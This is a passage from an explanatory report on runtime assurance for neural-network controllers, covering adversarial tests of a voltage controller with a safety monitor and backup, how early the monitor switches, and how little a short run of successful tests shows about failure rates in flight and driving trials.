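The network settled the voltage about 30% faster than the backup and never triggered the monitor in these runs. An attack algorithm searched for weaknesses by shifting starting states slightly in directions that made the network's commands worse. Starting from each of the 19 adversarial states it found, the network alone later broke the voltage limit, but no run did with the monitor and backup in place.

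The attack appears to have changed the actual starting state, not just the network's reading of it, so the monitor still received the true state. The result therefore doesn't cover an attacker who feeds false readings to both the network and the monitor through a shared sensor.

Damare and colleagues also measured how early the monitor switches, using a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched after 127.4 periods, and the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The switch happened at 492.1 volts, 0.46% below the limit of 494.4. That margin is larger than the model differences in the table, but the proof doesn't cover those differences, and they left noise to future work.

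The network ran on a computer outside the simulator, so its commands arrived one period late. The safety check was still valid because the monitor ran inside the simulator and compared each command with the current state. The network was also retrained while the backup was in control. With the two more cautious of three rules for returning control, the retrained networks no longer failed from any of the adversarial states. With the least cautious rule, some still failed because the backup returned control sooner, leaving less time for retraining.

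### How much a run of successes establishes

If each test fails independently with the same probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes in a row, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability less than 5%. For large n, this puts an upper limit on p of about 3/n.

At 95% confidence, fourteen successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 19%. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about three million runs without a failure. The F-16 flights weren't a random sample, so the 19% only illustrates how little 14 successes can establish. The flights were more informative in another way, because the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits for minutes, which might rarely happen in years of normal flying.

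The driving tests described earlier were also small. Synergistic Simplex had no collisions in 10 simulated runs with an obstacle in the car's lane, but its failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 26%. The delivery robot's three successful runs on an urban track are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

Road mileage could provide more evidence, but it has to be evidence about the right component. Suppose a carmaker pairs a conventional safety system with an end-to-end driving network, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands or a planned path. Showing that the car has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without one. If the safety system has to intervene once per million miles, that distance includes only about 300 interventions. Even if all of them succeed, the safety system's true failure rate could still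 be as high as 1% per intervention. Retraining the network could also change the situations in which the safety system has to act.

A proof for the safety system would not depend on the network's driving record, but it would need a recoverable set for real traffic. Perception Simplex's guarantee, for instance, doesn't cover oncoming vehicles, and a car could drive many safe miles without meeting one.

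Random tests are especially poor at finding a discontinuity in the backup, because the states where a left and a right turn are equally good form a thin surface, and an aircraft will almost never be exactly on it. Engineers would have to look for it deliberately, for example by starting simulations on both sides of the surface, adding sensor errors and recording whether the backup ever switches turn direction.
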